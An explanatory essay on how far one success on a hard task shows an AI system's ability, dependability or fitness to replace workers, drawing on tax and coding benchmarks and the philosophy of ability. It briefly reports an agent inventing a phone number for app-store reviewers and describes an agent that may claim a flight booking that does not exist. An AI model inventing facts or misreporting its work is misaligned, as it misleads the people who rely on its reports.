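# What one success on a hard task shows about an AI system: demonstration, capability and reliability

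## The four claims a first success can be taken to support

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does something hard for the first time, its makers or testers usually publish an account of it. Most people read this account of one success to learn whether the system would manage the next job of the same sort, how often it would fail, and whether anyone still has to employ a person for the work. How far one success supports such conclusions is partly a question of statistics and partly a philosophical question about what "can" means.

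The question has some urgency in late 2026 because AI systems now prove famous conjectures in mathematics but still fail most of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In that test, human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with a paid professional's, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains.

Take an invented case. An accounting firm gives an AI agent the ledgers and past filings of a company that makes garden furniture. Some hours later the agent hands back the company's tax return. Two accountants check it line by line and find no error. This is the first attempt of its kind that anybody has recorded, and the firm announces it. A reader of the announcement might draw any of four conclusions:

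1. The record: the agent prepared this return correctly, once.
2. Ability: the agent is able to prepare such returns.
3. Dependability: the agent prepares such returns correctly as a matter of course.
4. Replacement: the agent can take over the preparation of such returns from people.

The claims rise in strength because each needs evidence that the one before it does not supply. However, a stronger claim does not always entail a weaker one. An agent might be able to prepare returns that nobody ever gave it, so it could have the ability without any record. If the accountants checked the work well, the firm's announcement establishes the record. It also gives some support to the claim of ability, but almost no evidence about the rest.

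### Model, agent, attempt and success rate

An agent is a model and a scaffold working together. The model is a large neural network that takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a ledger or fill in a form on its own, so engineers surround it with a scaffold, which is software that passes it instructions, runs the tools it calls, feeds back the results, and may check the work or start another attempt. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "agent" in the same sense.

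The scaffold's contribution is easy to underrate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested one model, Devstral-2, in two scaffolds on the same 500 software repairs. The model completed an average of 63.5% of the repairs in the researchers' own minimal scaffold and 34.9% in the other. "The model can do this" is therefore usually shorthand for a claim about the model in one particular scaffold, and the furniture maker's return is evidence about the accounting firm's whole setup.

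An attempt is one run of an agent at one task, ending in success or failure. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. Researchers commonly measure it with a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for grading them, so that different agents face the same work. A demonstration is a documented success without a measured rate over a known number of attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with several demonstrations from testing. The models designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and in 30 hours they formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means they wrote it in a form that a computer can check. The opening list does not give the number of attempts.

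A success rate also depends on what the graders count as success, so one benchmark can support both optimistic and pessimistic claims. In DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a Columbia University benchmark of 55 made-up US individual tax cases, Claude Fable 5.1 filled in 91.9% of the checked fields correctly and reached the right final outcome on 81.8% of the returns. Under the strictest rule, which requires every checked field on a return to be right, the best of nine models was Claude Opus 5.5, at 64.0%.

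### What each claim needs

The record needs the least evidence, but it needs more than the agent's closing message. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The record also requires knowing what people contributed. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The app went live, but the agent forgot where certain credentials were, and a person had to step in. The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. It is true that the agent published an app, but a full record includes the one avoidable intervention and the invented phone number. An agent with internet access may also have looked up a finished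 answer instead of working one out.

The claim of ability uses the word "such", so it also covers all the companies whose returns the firm never tried. Evidence for it would include correct returns for businesses that differ in ways that matter to the tax, for example one with losses from earlier years or one that has just merged, and some reason to think that the first success was more than luck. Kapoor and colleagues say that when the chance of success is low, a single success may show that a task is feasible but give little information about a typical attempt.

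They nevertheless defend running a long task once or a few times. Repetition can be too expensive. The app cost about $1,000, and an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) cost about $20,000. The more important reason is that what an agent manages today under favourable conditions may soon become widespread, so its best case is useful as an early warning. That is a good reason to publish demonstrations, but a warning about what may be coming doesn't help the accounting firm decide whether to trust the next return.

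The firm needs evidence of dependability for that, which means counting failures as well as successes. Anthropic's engineers separate the two questions in their own testing. A hard task starts in a collection of tasks that the agent mostly fails, which the engineers use to answer "Can we do this at all?" Once the agent passes regularly, the task can move to a second collection, which they run continuously to answer "Can we still do this reliably?" They look for a pass rate near 100% on the second collection.

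A single case can mislead badly about the count. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, the closest real benchmark to the furniture maker's return, has 193 private test questions on US tax, mostly corporate. Tax professionals wrote the questions and listed the points that a correct answer must contain. Vals AI also published the results of 18 models on one sample question, about how New York and California credit a business owner for tax that the business has already paid. Only Grok 4.6 satisfied every check. Twelve models scored zero, including those that came second and third on the full benchmark. Anyone who saw only this question would have picked Grok 4.6 as the model to rely on. Over the full test, it gave a completely correct answer 33.16% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.1, which had missed two details on the sample question, led with 49.22%.

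Even a well-measured success rate doesn't fully capture dependability. Suppose two agents each get 90% of returns right. One fails only on companies with foreign subsidiaries, which the firm can send to an accountant, while the other's failures follow no pattern that anybody can find. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider it the main fault of average scores that they hide such differences. They borrow a fuller definition of reliability from aviation and nuclear engineering, in which a reliable agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, holds up when conditions change, gives usable signs of when it is likely to be wrong, and does limited harm when it fails. They ran 15 models on two benchmarks, five times per task, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another run. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy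 had risen much faster than their combined reliability score. They acknowledge that choosing what goes into such a score is partly a matter of judgment, and they used only one scaffold per benchmark. In *New Paper*, an essay on the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare the usual practice of running a benchmark once to stress-testing a car a single time in perfect weather.

The claim that a system can replace workers also depends on facts about the job and the people who now do it. Preparing a return is only one part of a tax department's work. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) splits tax filing into collecting the documents, entering the information and calculating the result. It tests models only on the calculation and gives them the information they need in perfect order. DAPLab's later benchmark is closer to the job, because the agent has to notice that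 facts are missing and get them by questioning a simulated taxpayer.

It also matters who checks the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous worker. Its success rate therefore can't establish whether it is good enough unless the role is also specified. The accountants' own error rate would be relevant too, since nobody expects them to be perfect. One direct way to test whether AI can replace workers is to give it actual work. Hong (2026) did this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, using six models and tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

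### Denying ability and denying dependability

People who write about the limitations of AI claim that a system, or a kind of system, cannot do something or does not do it dependably. They are therefore denying either ability or dependability. Someone who denied the record would instead be disputing what happened one afternoon at the accounting firm, and someone who denied replacement would be making a claim about accounting firms as well as about the agent.

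Bock and colleagues made both kinds of limitation claim in a single paper. In mid-2025 they gave four models 51 fairly simple individual tax returns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32.35% of them exactly right. They ran each model four times at each setting, and the share of returns that a model got right on every run shrank as they counted more runs. From this they concluded that the leading models "cannot reliably calculate taxes", which denies dependability but is compatible with the models' correct returns. They also reported that the models consistently failed on particular parts of tax law, such as the Child Tax Credit, which comes much closer to denying an ability, though a narrow one. The models are long out of date, but the two claims still show how the phrase "AI can't do taxes" conflates unreliability with inability.

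### Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

The gap between ability and dependability arises largely because an agent does not do the same thing every time. The first reason for this variation is how a model generates text. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks a token other than the most likely one. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) notes that at any temperature above zero, the same request can produce different responses.

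The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already chosen, so a small difference early in a run can grow. In one attempt at the furniture maker's return, the agent might happen to open last year's filing first and learn how the company values its timber, while in another it might start from the ledger and guess the valuation method.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this by running twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each over the 500 repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Their token-by-token comparison showed that runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and went on to different strategies. Although nothing changed between runs, the highest and lowest overall scores of a single combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual tasks varied far more than those totals suggest.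 One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% on all five. It therefore had both successes and failures on 37.4% of the tasks, and a person who watched only one try at any of these could have seen either result.

Some of this variation remains even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most likely token. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The order can depend on how a server groups one user's request with other people's. If two tokens are almost equally likely, those last digits can determine which one is chosen. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a user who sends the same request twice may get two different answers purely because of the grouping. At temperature zero, one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested scored from 19.8%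 to 25.2% over its ten runs.

Engineers can remove this source of variation with specially written code, and some have obtained outputs that match bit for bit. But a repeatable run isn't necessarily a successful one, because an agent that repeats a run exactly also repeats its mistakes. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 in the minimal scaffold reduced the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

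The other reasons lie outside the model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a capable agent may fail because it runs into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out), a limit on the number of requests, or a button that does not respond. The company that hosts the model may replace it with a newer version under the same name. People also seldom phrase a request the same way twice. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models coped with deliberate tool failures, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing the meaning. If the accounting firm tries its agent on the same ledgers a month later, with a request typed by a different employee, both the agent and the task may well be slightly different.

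## Whether doing something once shows the ability to do it

Suppose the accounting firm runs its agent on the furniture maker's ledgers a second time, and the agent gets the return wrong. One partner says the agent can obviously do the job, because it did the job last month. The other says last month was luck. They agree about what happened on both attempts but disagree about what "can" means. Philosophers have long argued over that word, mostly using examples from darts and golf, and two of them have applied the argument to AI models.

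### The lucky throw and the missed putt

According to what philosophers call the success intuition, anyone who did something was able to do it. According to the control intuition, being able to do something means having it, in some sense, under one's control, so a fluke shows no ability. Most people find both plausible. Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?* illustrates this with a case inspired by Kenny's *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* (1976). A darts player who has trouble hitting the board at all throws a dart and hits the bullseye by pure luck. Afterwards it sounds undeniable that the player was able to hit the bullseye on that throw. But if the player had said beforehand "I can hit the bullseye on this throw", everyone would have taken it for an empty boast.

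A single failure is less puzzling than a single success. In the lecture "Ifs and Cans", reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers* (1961), Austin describes a golfer who misses a very short putt and is furious with himself because he could have holed it. The golfer tried, and he means that he could have holed that putt in exactly those conditions, not that he would have holed it on a smoother green. Austin thinks that further putts might well confirm this. If that is right, one failure does not disprove an ability. Austin nevertheless accepted that one success proves an ability. In a passage that Boylan quotes, he wrote that if a golfer sinks a putt, it follows "according to ordinary English" that the golfer has the ability to do it.

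These rules would be generous if applied to AI. A company could run an agent a thousand times and publish the one success, which would count as proof of the ability even though the other 999 attempts failed.

Kenny argued against the success intuition with a card example, which *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2023) retells. Alice shuffles an ordinary deck and is about to draw a card at random. Kenny denies that she can draw a red card and denies that she can draw a black one, because the colour isn't up to her. But she is certain to draw one or the other. If drawing a card of some colour showed that she could draw that colour, she would have one of the two abilities that Kenny says she lacks.

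Boylan extends this argument with a darts player who always hits the board but can't control where. If the board is divided into a million numbered regions, the dart must land in one of them. So if success shows ability, there is a particular region that the player can hit on this throw. That would be an extraordinary claim for a bad player to make, yet the success intuition makes it trivially true.

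### Before the throw and after it

Boylan's solution starts from Aristotle's idea that the past is settled while the future is open. On his account, the claim that someone can do something is true when at least one option open to that person settles that they will do it, and false when every option settles that they won't. Otherwise the claim is indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false.

Suppose three darts players each say "I can hit the bullseye on this throw". The first is an expert with a shot that never misses, so the claim is true. The second is so bad that every throw misses the board, so the claim is false. The third has no shot that guarantees a bullseye but several that might produce one, so the claim is indeterminate, and it stays indeterminate even if the dart is about to hit. Strictly speaking, then, success does not entail ability, because the third player may hit the bullseye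 even though it was not yet true before the throw that he could.

After the throw, the outcome is settled, and the throw that the player chose is an option that led to the bullseye. So "I was able to hit the bullseye on that throw" is true, and past success does entail past ability. The account also explains why "I can't hit the bullseye on this throw, but I will" sounds absurd, because "I can't" is true only if every option ends in a miss.

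This makes the first partner right, but only in a weak sense of "able". On Boylan's view, even the worst darts player in the pub has this past ability after one lucky throw, and nobody could use it to predict the next throw. Saying that the agent was able, in this sense, to prepare last month's return adds almost nothing to the record that it did.

### What people say about the chances

Mandelkern used to be closer to the view that ability requires control. *Agentive Modals* (2016), which he wrote with Schultheis and Boylan, described an ability claim as a kind of "hypothetical guarantee". In his later paper, Mandelkern reports that the way people put numbers on abilities convinced him of the opposite.

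Susie is a small child who flings darts at the board and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. At three o'clock she will throw again. What is the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye? The natural answer, according to Mandelkern and the people he informally polled, is 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer would have to be zero, since everybody is sure that Susie has no control over where her darts go. If ability were the bare possibility of success, the answer would be close to 100%, since everybody is sure that a lucky hit is possible. The answer that people give is the chance that she hits the bullseye if she tries:

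P(S can do X) = P(S does X, given that S tries to do X)

Mandelkern gives a basketball example that suggests people don't simply hear "can hit" as "will hit". Ginger makes 10% of her free throws, and a coach is equally likely to choose any of five players, including her, to take a shot. The chance that Ginger will make the shot is 2%, but the chance that she can make it still seems to be 10%.

Probability theory then supports the success intuition. If one claim entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. In all of Mandelkern's cases, it is at least as probable that the person can do the thing as that they try and do it, as we would expect if success entailed ability. He similarly holds that there is a 50% chance that Alice can draw a red card. In his view, she shouldn't assert that she can, because she doesn't know it, but Kenny was wrong to call the claim false.

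A handful of cases and an informal poll are weak evidence, though the answers sound right. The answers also seem to be less of a problem for Boylan's account than for the view that "Susie can hit the bullseye" is plainly false. People give a 50% chance to "the coin will land heads" while the outcome is still open, and on Boylan's account Susie's ability is open in much the same way.

### One throw and throws in general

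Boylan and Mandelkern are both arguing about a single throw at a single time. Philosophers call the ability to do something on a particular occasion a specific ability, and they contrast it with a general ability, such as being able to hit bullseyes. There is hardly any dispute about whether one success shows a general ability. Mandelkern writes that doing something once "obviously doesn't show that you can do it in general". A person can also have a general ability without the specific one. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, cites a trained tennis player who is miles from the nearest court and has no racket. The player is able to serve in general but not on that occasion.

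This distinction resolves much of the partners' disagreement. The first partner may well be right that the agent was able to prepare that return on that day. But the firm wants to know whether the agent can prepare such returns in general, and even defenders of the success intuition agree that one success doesn't prove a general ability.

What would be proof depends on what a general ability is. Jaster's answer is that it is a matter of proportion. Consider all the relevant situations in which a person might intend to do X, including the many that never come about. The person has the ability if he or she does X in a large enough share of them. Jaster calls this share the modal success rate ("modal" because it covers possible situations as well as actual ones):

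modal success rate = (relevant situations in which S intends to do X and does it) ÷ (relevant situations in which S intends to do X)

The modal success rate is the share of successes across the situations in which someone might try, whereas a track record covers only the occasions that actually arose. A track record is evidence about the modal success rate but can mislead. Jaster quotes the legal philosopher Tony Honoré on a typist who says that she can type sixty words a minute. She is claiming more than that she once reached sixty by a fluke. If that fluke were her only attempt, her track record would be perfect, but she would succeed in only a tiny share of the situations in which she might try. Austin's golfer missed his putt but still has the ability, because he would hole nearly all such putts.

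Jaster says that context determines which situations are relevant and how large a share is large enough. Someone who has driven a car twice can truthfully say "I can drive" when the job is to move a car across an empty parking lot, and "I can't drive" when it is to take the car through a crowded city. Jaster also notes that one person can be better at something than another in ways other than reliability. We rate an archer by how often the arrow hits the target, but a pianist mainly by how well the piece sounds. An AI agent's work can vary in both reliability and quality, since a tax return may be entirely right, right except for one box, or hopeless.

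This definition is hard to apply directly to an AI model because it is disputed whether models intend anything. Jaster has a second version for abilities such as hearing and digesting, which replaces the intention with a trigger such as a sound or a meal. If a user's request counted as the trigger, a model trained to refuse requests for phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) would count as unable to write them, which is the wrong conclusion for anyone worried about misuse.

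### Why one correct answer is a bad test for a model

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, set out to define ability for models in particular. They use "capability" and "ability" interchangeably to mean general ability. "The model" refers only to the core function that scores the possible next tokens. They treat everything else a test needs as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the temperature, the rule for drawing tokens, and the tools.

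One success isn't enough to show that a model can do X, because the model may have succeeded by chance. Suppose we test a model by running it once on a single task that calls for X, under some fixed background conditions. We conclude that it has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails. Now suppose we test a man called Kevin the same way, after he says that he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Somebody hands him one vase, a forgery, and he says "forgery". He passes the test, but he could have got the same answer by tossing a coin.

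To make the flaw clearer, Harding and Sharadin invent a model called UNIFORM. It ignores its input and draws each token at random from its whole vocabulary, with every token equally likely. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM has a 1 in 10^50 chance of producing any given ten-token answer. Because the chance isn't zero, for any answer a real model has ever given, UNIFORM could give the same answer to the same question. On a run where it did, it would pass the one-task test for translation or tax law. Yet Harding and Sharadin conclude that very few claims of ability are true of UNIFORM.

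*Ability, control, and chance* (Schwarz, 2021) defends a weak sense of "can" in which a person can do something if some action available to them would amount to doing it. Someone who doesn't know the digits of pi can still recite the first ten, because they can say "three", "one", "four" and so on. Schwarz says that he can even beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, by moving the pieces in a certain way. His theory also suggests that a program that outputs random symbols can translate *War and Peace*, though he admits that his intuitions about such cases are unclear. There may well be such a sense of "can", but it is of little use for testing AI, because in that sense practically every model can write practically anything.

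### Three requirements

From the failure of the one-task test Harding and Sharadin derive three things that a good account of capability must do.

An account of ability must treat reliability as evidence. Other things being equal, the more reliably a model does X, the stronger the evidence that it can do X. This would also explain why a few hand-picked examples are weak evidence.

An account of ability must also separate competence from performance, a distinction Harding and Sharadin take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what a person or model does on a particular occasion. Kevin may know Ming vases well and still go wrong in a badly lit room, just as Austin's golfer may miss. Models are very sensitive to how they are prompted. Many do better when the prompt tells them to reason step by step or includes a few solved examples, and it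 is more natural to say that a better prompt draws out an ability than that it creates one. Given these two requirements, one might say that a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it does X reliably. Harding and Sharadin suspect that most AI researchers work with an idea like this.

They reject it because a success can be coincidental. Kevin may sort a roomful of vases correctly because he has seen every one of them before, with its label. Or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, in a room where the worn ones all happen to be forgeries. He has not shown in either case that he can detect forgeries, however high his score. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that crude rules of thumb explained much of its success, such as accepting a conclusion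 that shares enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which those rules give the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. So the third requirement is that an account explain why coincidental successes are not evidence of ability and give some way to spot them.

Harding and Sharadin argue that a model can do X without this being evidence that it has an ability to do X. If that seems odd, they reply, it is because we are using a different sense of "can", which means only that circumstances allowed something to happen. Boylan and Mandelkern would probably disagree, since they think that the lucky darts player was able to hit the bullseye in the ordinary sense of ability. Harding and Sharadin don't need to settle this disagreement, because the lucky player's ability was specific to one throw and they are concerned with general ability.

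### The definition and the sum

The definition that they arrive at revives an old idea of David Hume's, that to be able to do something is to succeed if one chooses to do it. In slightly simplified form:

> A model can do X if and only if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds in doing X, across the range of tasks that call for X, when the best explanation of its output is that the output was aimed at doing X.

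For short, they say that the model "tries" to do X when its output is best explained in this way. They are not crediting it with a will. An explanation is good, in their view, if it correctly predicts what would happen in slightly different circumstances, and so one can test for "trying" by changing the input and watching the output. A model's output was aimed at doing X if it passes both parts of the test:

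- When the input changes in a way that matters to X, the output changes.
- When the input changes in a way that doesn't matter to X, the output stays the same.

Their worked example is the sum 23 + 34. Suppose a user asks a model for the sum and the model answers 57, which is correct. Suppose that on another occasion the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the same sum. The answer is again 57. On a third occasion the user tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, asks for the sum, and by luck gets 57 once more. Three correct answers, and only the first has anything to do with addition. Changing the input brings out the difference:

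| What the user asks for | Output if 23 becomes 24 | Output if "+" becomes "plus" | What the model was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 58 | 57 | Adding |
| 57, whatever the question, and then the sum | 57 | 57 | Repeating a number |
| A random number from 50 to 60, and then the sum | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | Picking at random |

The second model fails the first part of the test because its answer should have changed and didn't. The third fails the second part because its answer should stay at 57 and probably won't. If asked the original question repeatedly, the third model would also be right about one time in eleven, so even a success rate well above zero can be pure coincidence.

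The accounting firm could do the same with the furniture maker's ledgers. If an accountant raises the value of the timber in stock, the taxable profit should change by an amount the accountant can work out. If the accountant only reorders the ledger pages, nothing on the return should change.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. For some abilities, such as translation, nearly any change to the input matters, so there are almost no harmless changes to try. Behaviour alone also can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs for every input. They suggest that in such cases researchers may have to look at the computations inside the model.

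The definition and the test together give a procedure for deciding whether a model can do X:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and generate many tasks that call for it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Under each set, run the model on all the tasks.
4. Using a test chosen in advance, throw out every output that was not aimed at doing X.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the tasks that remain, it can do X. If there is none, it can't.

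Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 sums. With one prompt, the model responds to 40 of them by chatting about arithmetic instead of adding, and it gets 156 of the other 160 right. The evaluator leaves out those 40 and scores the model 156 out of 160. It doesn't matter if a second prompt gets only 100 correct sums out of 160, because doing well under one set of conditions is enough to show that the model can add.

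Step 4 is the unusual one, and it solves the problem of the phishing emails. A refusal is an output aimed at something other than writing the email, so the evaluator excludes it and it doesn't count against the model's ability. But if the evaluator excludes nearly every output, the verdict rests on very few cases, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model "tries" only on a narrow range of tasks. They also admit that their account has trouble with an imaginary model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it write hate speech. We would want to say that this model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. As a possible fix, they point to Mandelkern and colleagues, who also require that some action leading to the result be practically available.

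### A memorised answer

In 2023, researchers testing whether GPT-4 could tell causes from effects found that it had largely memorised a standard collection of test questions. High scores on that collection are therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model's outputs were aimed at repeating memorised material, and testing it on a question it had never seen would reveal this.

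That verdict is about general ability, and they add that a model which recites memorised answers may still have an ability specific to one workplace. An auctioneer who only handles vases that Kevin has memorised could sensibly employ him to spot forgeries. An agent that had memorised the answers to every question a tax helpline receives would serve it well until the law changed or someone asked a new question. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, Harding and Sharadin think it would be fair to say without qualification that he can detect forgeries. So they do not object to memorisation itself, which human accountants also use for tax rates. The test is poor evidence because its tasks happened to be among the memorised ones and the tasks that matter may not be.

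Memorisation is hard to rule out, because companies seldom publish their training data and it is unclear how much rewording makes a question count as new. It is least plausible for problems that nobody had solved before, since there was no finished answer to memorise.

### A model that is right once in a hundred tries

Suppose a model correctly answers a certain kind of problem about once in a hundred tries. Engineers put it in a scaffold that runs it repeatedly and passes each answer to a checker, which rejects the wrong ones. If the checker never errs, the resulting agent will nearly always find a correct answer within a few hundred tries. The agent is dependable even though the model hasn't changed, which makes it hard to say whether the model could solve these problems all along.

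Read literally, Harding and Sharadin's definition implies that a model could have an ability even if it needs a scaffold to succeed. A scaffold is a background condition, and the definition requires only that the model reliably succeed in some background conditions. But they also say that when a scaffold becomes especially complex, it is better to regard the model and scaffold together as a new model. In that case the new model has the ability, but the original may not. They call the choice of where to draw the line largely a matter of convention. That is reasonable enough, but it means that whether the original model has the ability can depend on that convention.

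This matters because UNIFORM, given the same checker and unlimited time, will also end up delivering only correct answers, even though all the knowledge is in the checker. Together they pass the test of changing the input, since their final answer changes when the problem does and stays correct when the problem is only reworded. To rule out UNIFORM, we have to apply the test to its output before the checker is used. The two cases look different there, because UNIFORM's wrong answers are noise, while a real model's typically address the given problem but contain an error such as an algebra slip or a missed case.

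Even then, the test needs adjusting. It requires the output to stay the same when the change doesn't matter, but a model that draws its tokens at random and is right once in a hundred times won't give the same output twice in a row, even for an identical input. An evaluator would have to compare many outputs from before the change with many from after it to see whether the overall pattern had shifted.

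Harding and Sharadin count the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" draws, among the background conditions. With the same seed and otherwise identical conditions, the draws come out the same. If X covers many different tasks, one lucky seed won't help with all of them. But if X is narrow, like proving one particular theorem, a lucky seed provides conditions in which the model succeeds every time, and the model would have the ability because of a single fluke. They can't intend this. The obvious fix is to require success over many seeds.

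For the model that is right once in a hundred tries, it seems best to judge the agent (the model in that scaffold) separately from the model alone. The agent can solve such problems. The model alone solves them 1% of the time, which is far better than chance and may be very valuable, but few people would say it can solve them unless they also gave the number. Judging the two separately also fits the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which one model's success rate nearly doubled from one scaffold to another.

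### How reliable is "reliably"?

Harding and Sharadin don't say what share of successes counts as reliable. They note in a footnote that the threshold depends on the capability. With hate speech, for instance, one might be concerned if the model produced it in even one situation. Jaster also leaves open what share is "large enough".

The definition of "can" doesn't need a fixed success rate, just as the definition of "tall" doesn't need a fixed height. Any fixed rate would give absurd results in some cases. The best hitters in baseball hit a home run in fewer than one in ten of their career at bats, and they can clearly hit home runs. But a surgeon whose patients survived an operation only one time in ten would not be able to perform it.

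But Harding and Sharadin want a framework for deciding claims about what models can do, not only a definition, and step 5 of their procedure ends in a yes or a no. That verdict depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, got about half of the questions in Vals AI's tax benchmark completely right, so it counts as able to answer questions on US business tax if the threshold is 40% but not if it is 90%. Two evaluators could follow every step carefully, get identical results and publish opposite verdicts. A company could also set a low threshold when it advertises a skill and a high one when it reports on a danger. Harding and Sharadin ask evaluators to fix the test for "trying" in advance, and they could have asked the same for the threshold.

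The definition also leaves open what the success rate should be a percentage of. It requires success across tasks but does not mention repeated attempts at the same task, which pass^k measures (the probability that all k attempts succeed). So the verdict may not show whether a model fails only on certain tasks or occasionally on all of them. Anyone who applies the procedure therefore has to add a threshold, a range of tasks and a number of repetitions, and ought to publish them with the verdict. Most readers would learn more from the success rate itself than from the word "can".

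Whatever threshold an evaluator chooses, the procedure can't establish that a model is unable to do X. The evaluator would have to know that the model wouldn't reliably succeed under any background conditions, but the procedure only involves trying several. Researchers tested language models for years before they found out how much it helped to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Until then, a careful evaluator could have followed the whole procedure and wrongly concluded that a model lacked an ability.

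## Which claims about a limitation one success refutes

An evaluator who wrongly concludes that a model can't do something usually learns of the mistake when somebody else gets the model to do it. How much of the evaluator's conclusion that success refutes depends on what the evaluator claimed. Suppose five sceptics each wrote down a claim about the limitations of the accounting firm's agent before it prepared the furniture maker's return, and the agent then prepared the return correctly and without help.

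| What the sceptic wrote | After the correct return |
|---|---|
| No AI agent can prepare a company's tax return | Refuted |
| This agent can't prepare a company's tax return | Refuted if it means "not even once", weakened if it denies a general ability |
| This agent gets every manufacturer's return wrong | Refuted, though "nearly every" would only be weakened |
| This agent usually gets such returns wrong | Left standing |
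| This agent gets returns right only by copying last year's figures | Left standing |

One success refutes a claim about a whole kind of system only if the successful system belongs to that kind. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that large language models are inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world unless engineers combine them with symbolic systems, which work by explicit rules. An agent that passes its sums to a calculator and its logic to code might count as such a combination, in which case none of its successes could refute Marcus's claim.

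A system may seem to lack an ability because of how the tester asked. Marcus had complained that GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, couldn't match lesser-known places with their languages. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet* (2022), tried the same sentences on a version of GPT-3. The model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which looked like the old failure. But when Alexander started a sentence about the first language of someone from Trenton, it wrote "English". This refuted the claim that this model couldn't connect Trenton with English, but not the claim about GPT-2.

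A claim about a class of tasks often accompanies a broader claim. Marcus wrote in 2022 that Google's Minerva model failed altogether at multiplying two unfamiliar four-digit numbers. One correct product would have refuted that, but it would have been only weak evidence against his broader claim that Minerva had no abstract idea of multiplication.

A success also doesn't count against the claim that a system usually fails. The best model that Bock and colleagues tested in 2025 got about a third of its tax returns exactly right, but it still usually got them wrong.

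The claim that a system succeeds only by some other means is the hardest to test, because it predicts the successes too. Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in 1904 for answering sums by stamping his foot. Hans watched his trainer and stopped when he sensed the man tense up. A thousand more correct sums could not have tested this explanation, but asking Hans questions when nobody he could see knew the answer did.

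### From a hard task to a general ability

People who are impressed by a hard success mostly take it as a sign of something more general. Written out, their argument is:

1. The system did X.
2. Doing X requires ability A.
3. Therefore, the system has ability A.

The argument is valid, and careful checking can establish that the system did X. The weak premise is usually that X requires A. People tend to believe it because a human would need A to do X, but that requirement may not apply to other systems. Anyone in Hans's audience would have used arithmetic to answer the same sums, and most of them didn't consider that a horse might answer without it.

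To conclude that a system lacks ability A because it failed at task X, critics have to assume that A is enough for success at X. The argument from success instead assumes that A is necessary for X. So critics can consistently treat a failure as evidence that a system lacks A without treating a success as evidence that it has A. For example, anyone who can multiply will get 7 × 8 right, so a wrong answer suggests that a person can't multiply, but a right answer may come from memory.

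However, the critics' premise is often false too. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, tested 12 leading models on questions about images and videos. They split each task into steps and sometimes put the correct answers to the earlier steps in the prompt. A model that puts photographs in the wrong order, for instance, may be bad at reasoning about time, or it may only have misjudged where the camera stood. On the tasks that call for reasoning, average accuracy rose from 41% to 72% when the models had the earlier answers, so much of the apparent weakness in reasoning came from misreading the images and videos. On tasks about space and time, however, nearly three quarters of the errors remained.

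Hu and colleagues also put wrong answers to the earlier steps in the prompt. On the reasoning tasks, 10 of the 12 models then did better than with no help. Hu and colleagues suggest that even a false answer can guide a model's reasoning. A correct final answer evidently doesn't always depend on correct intermediate ones, which makes it harder to infer the steps from the result.

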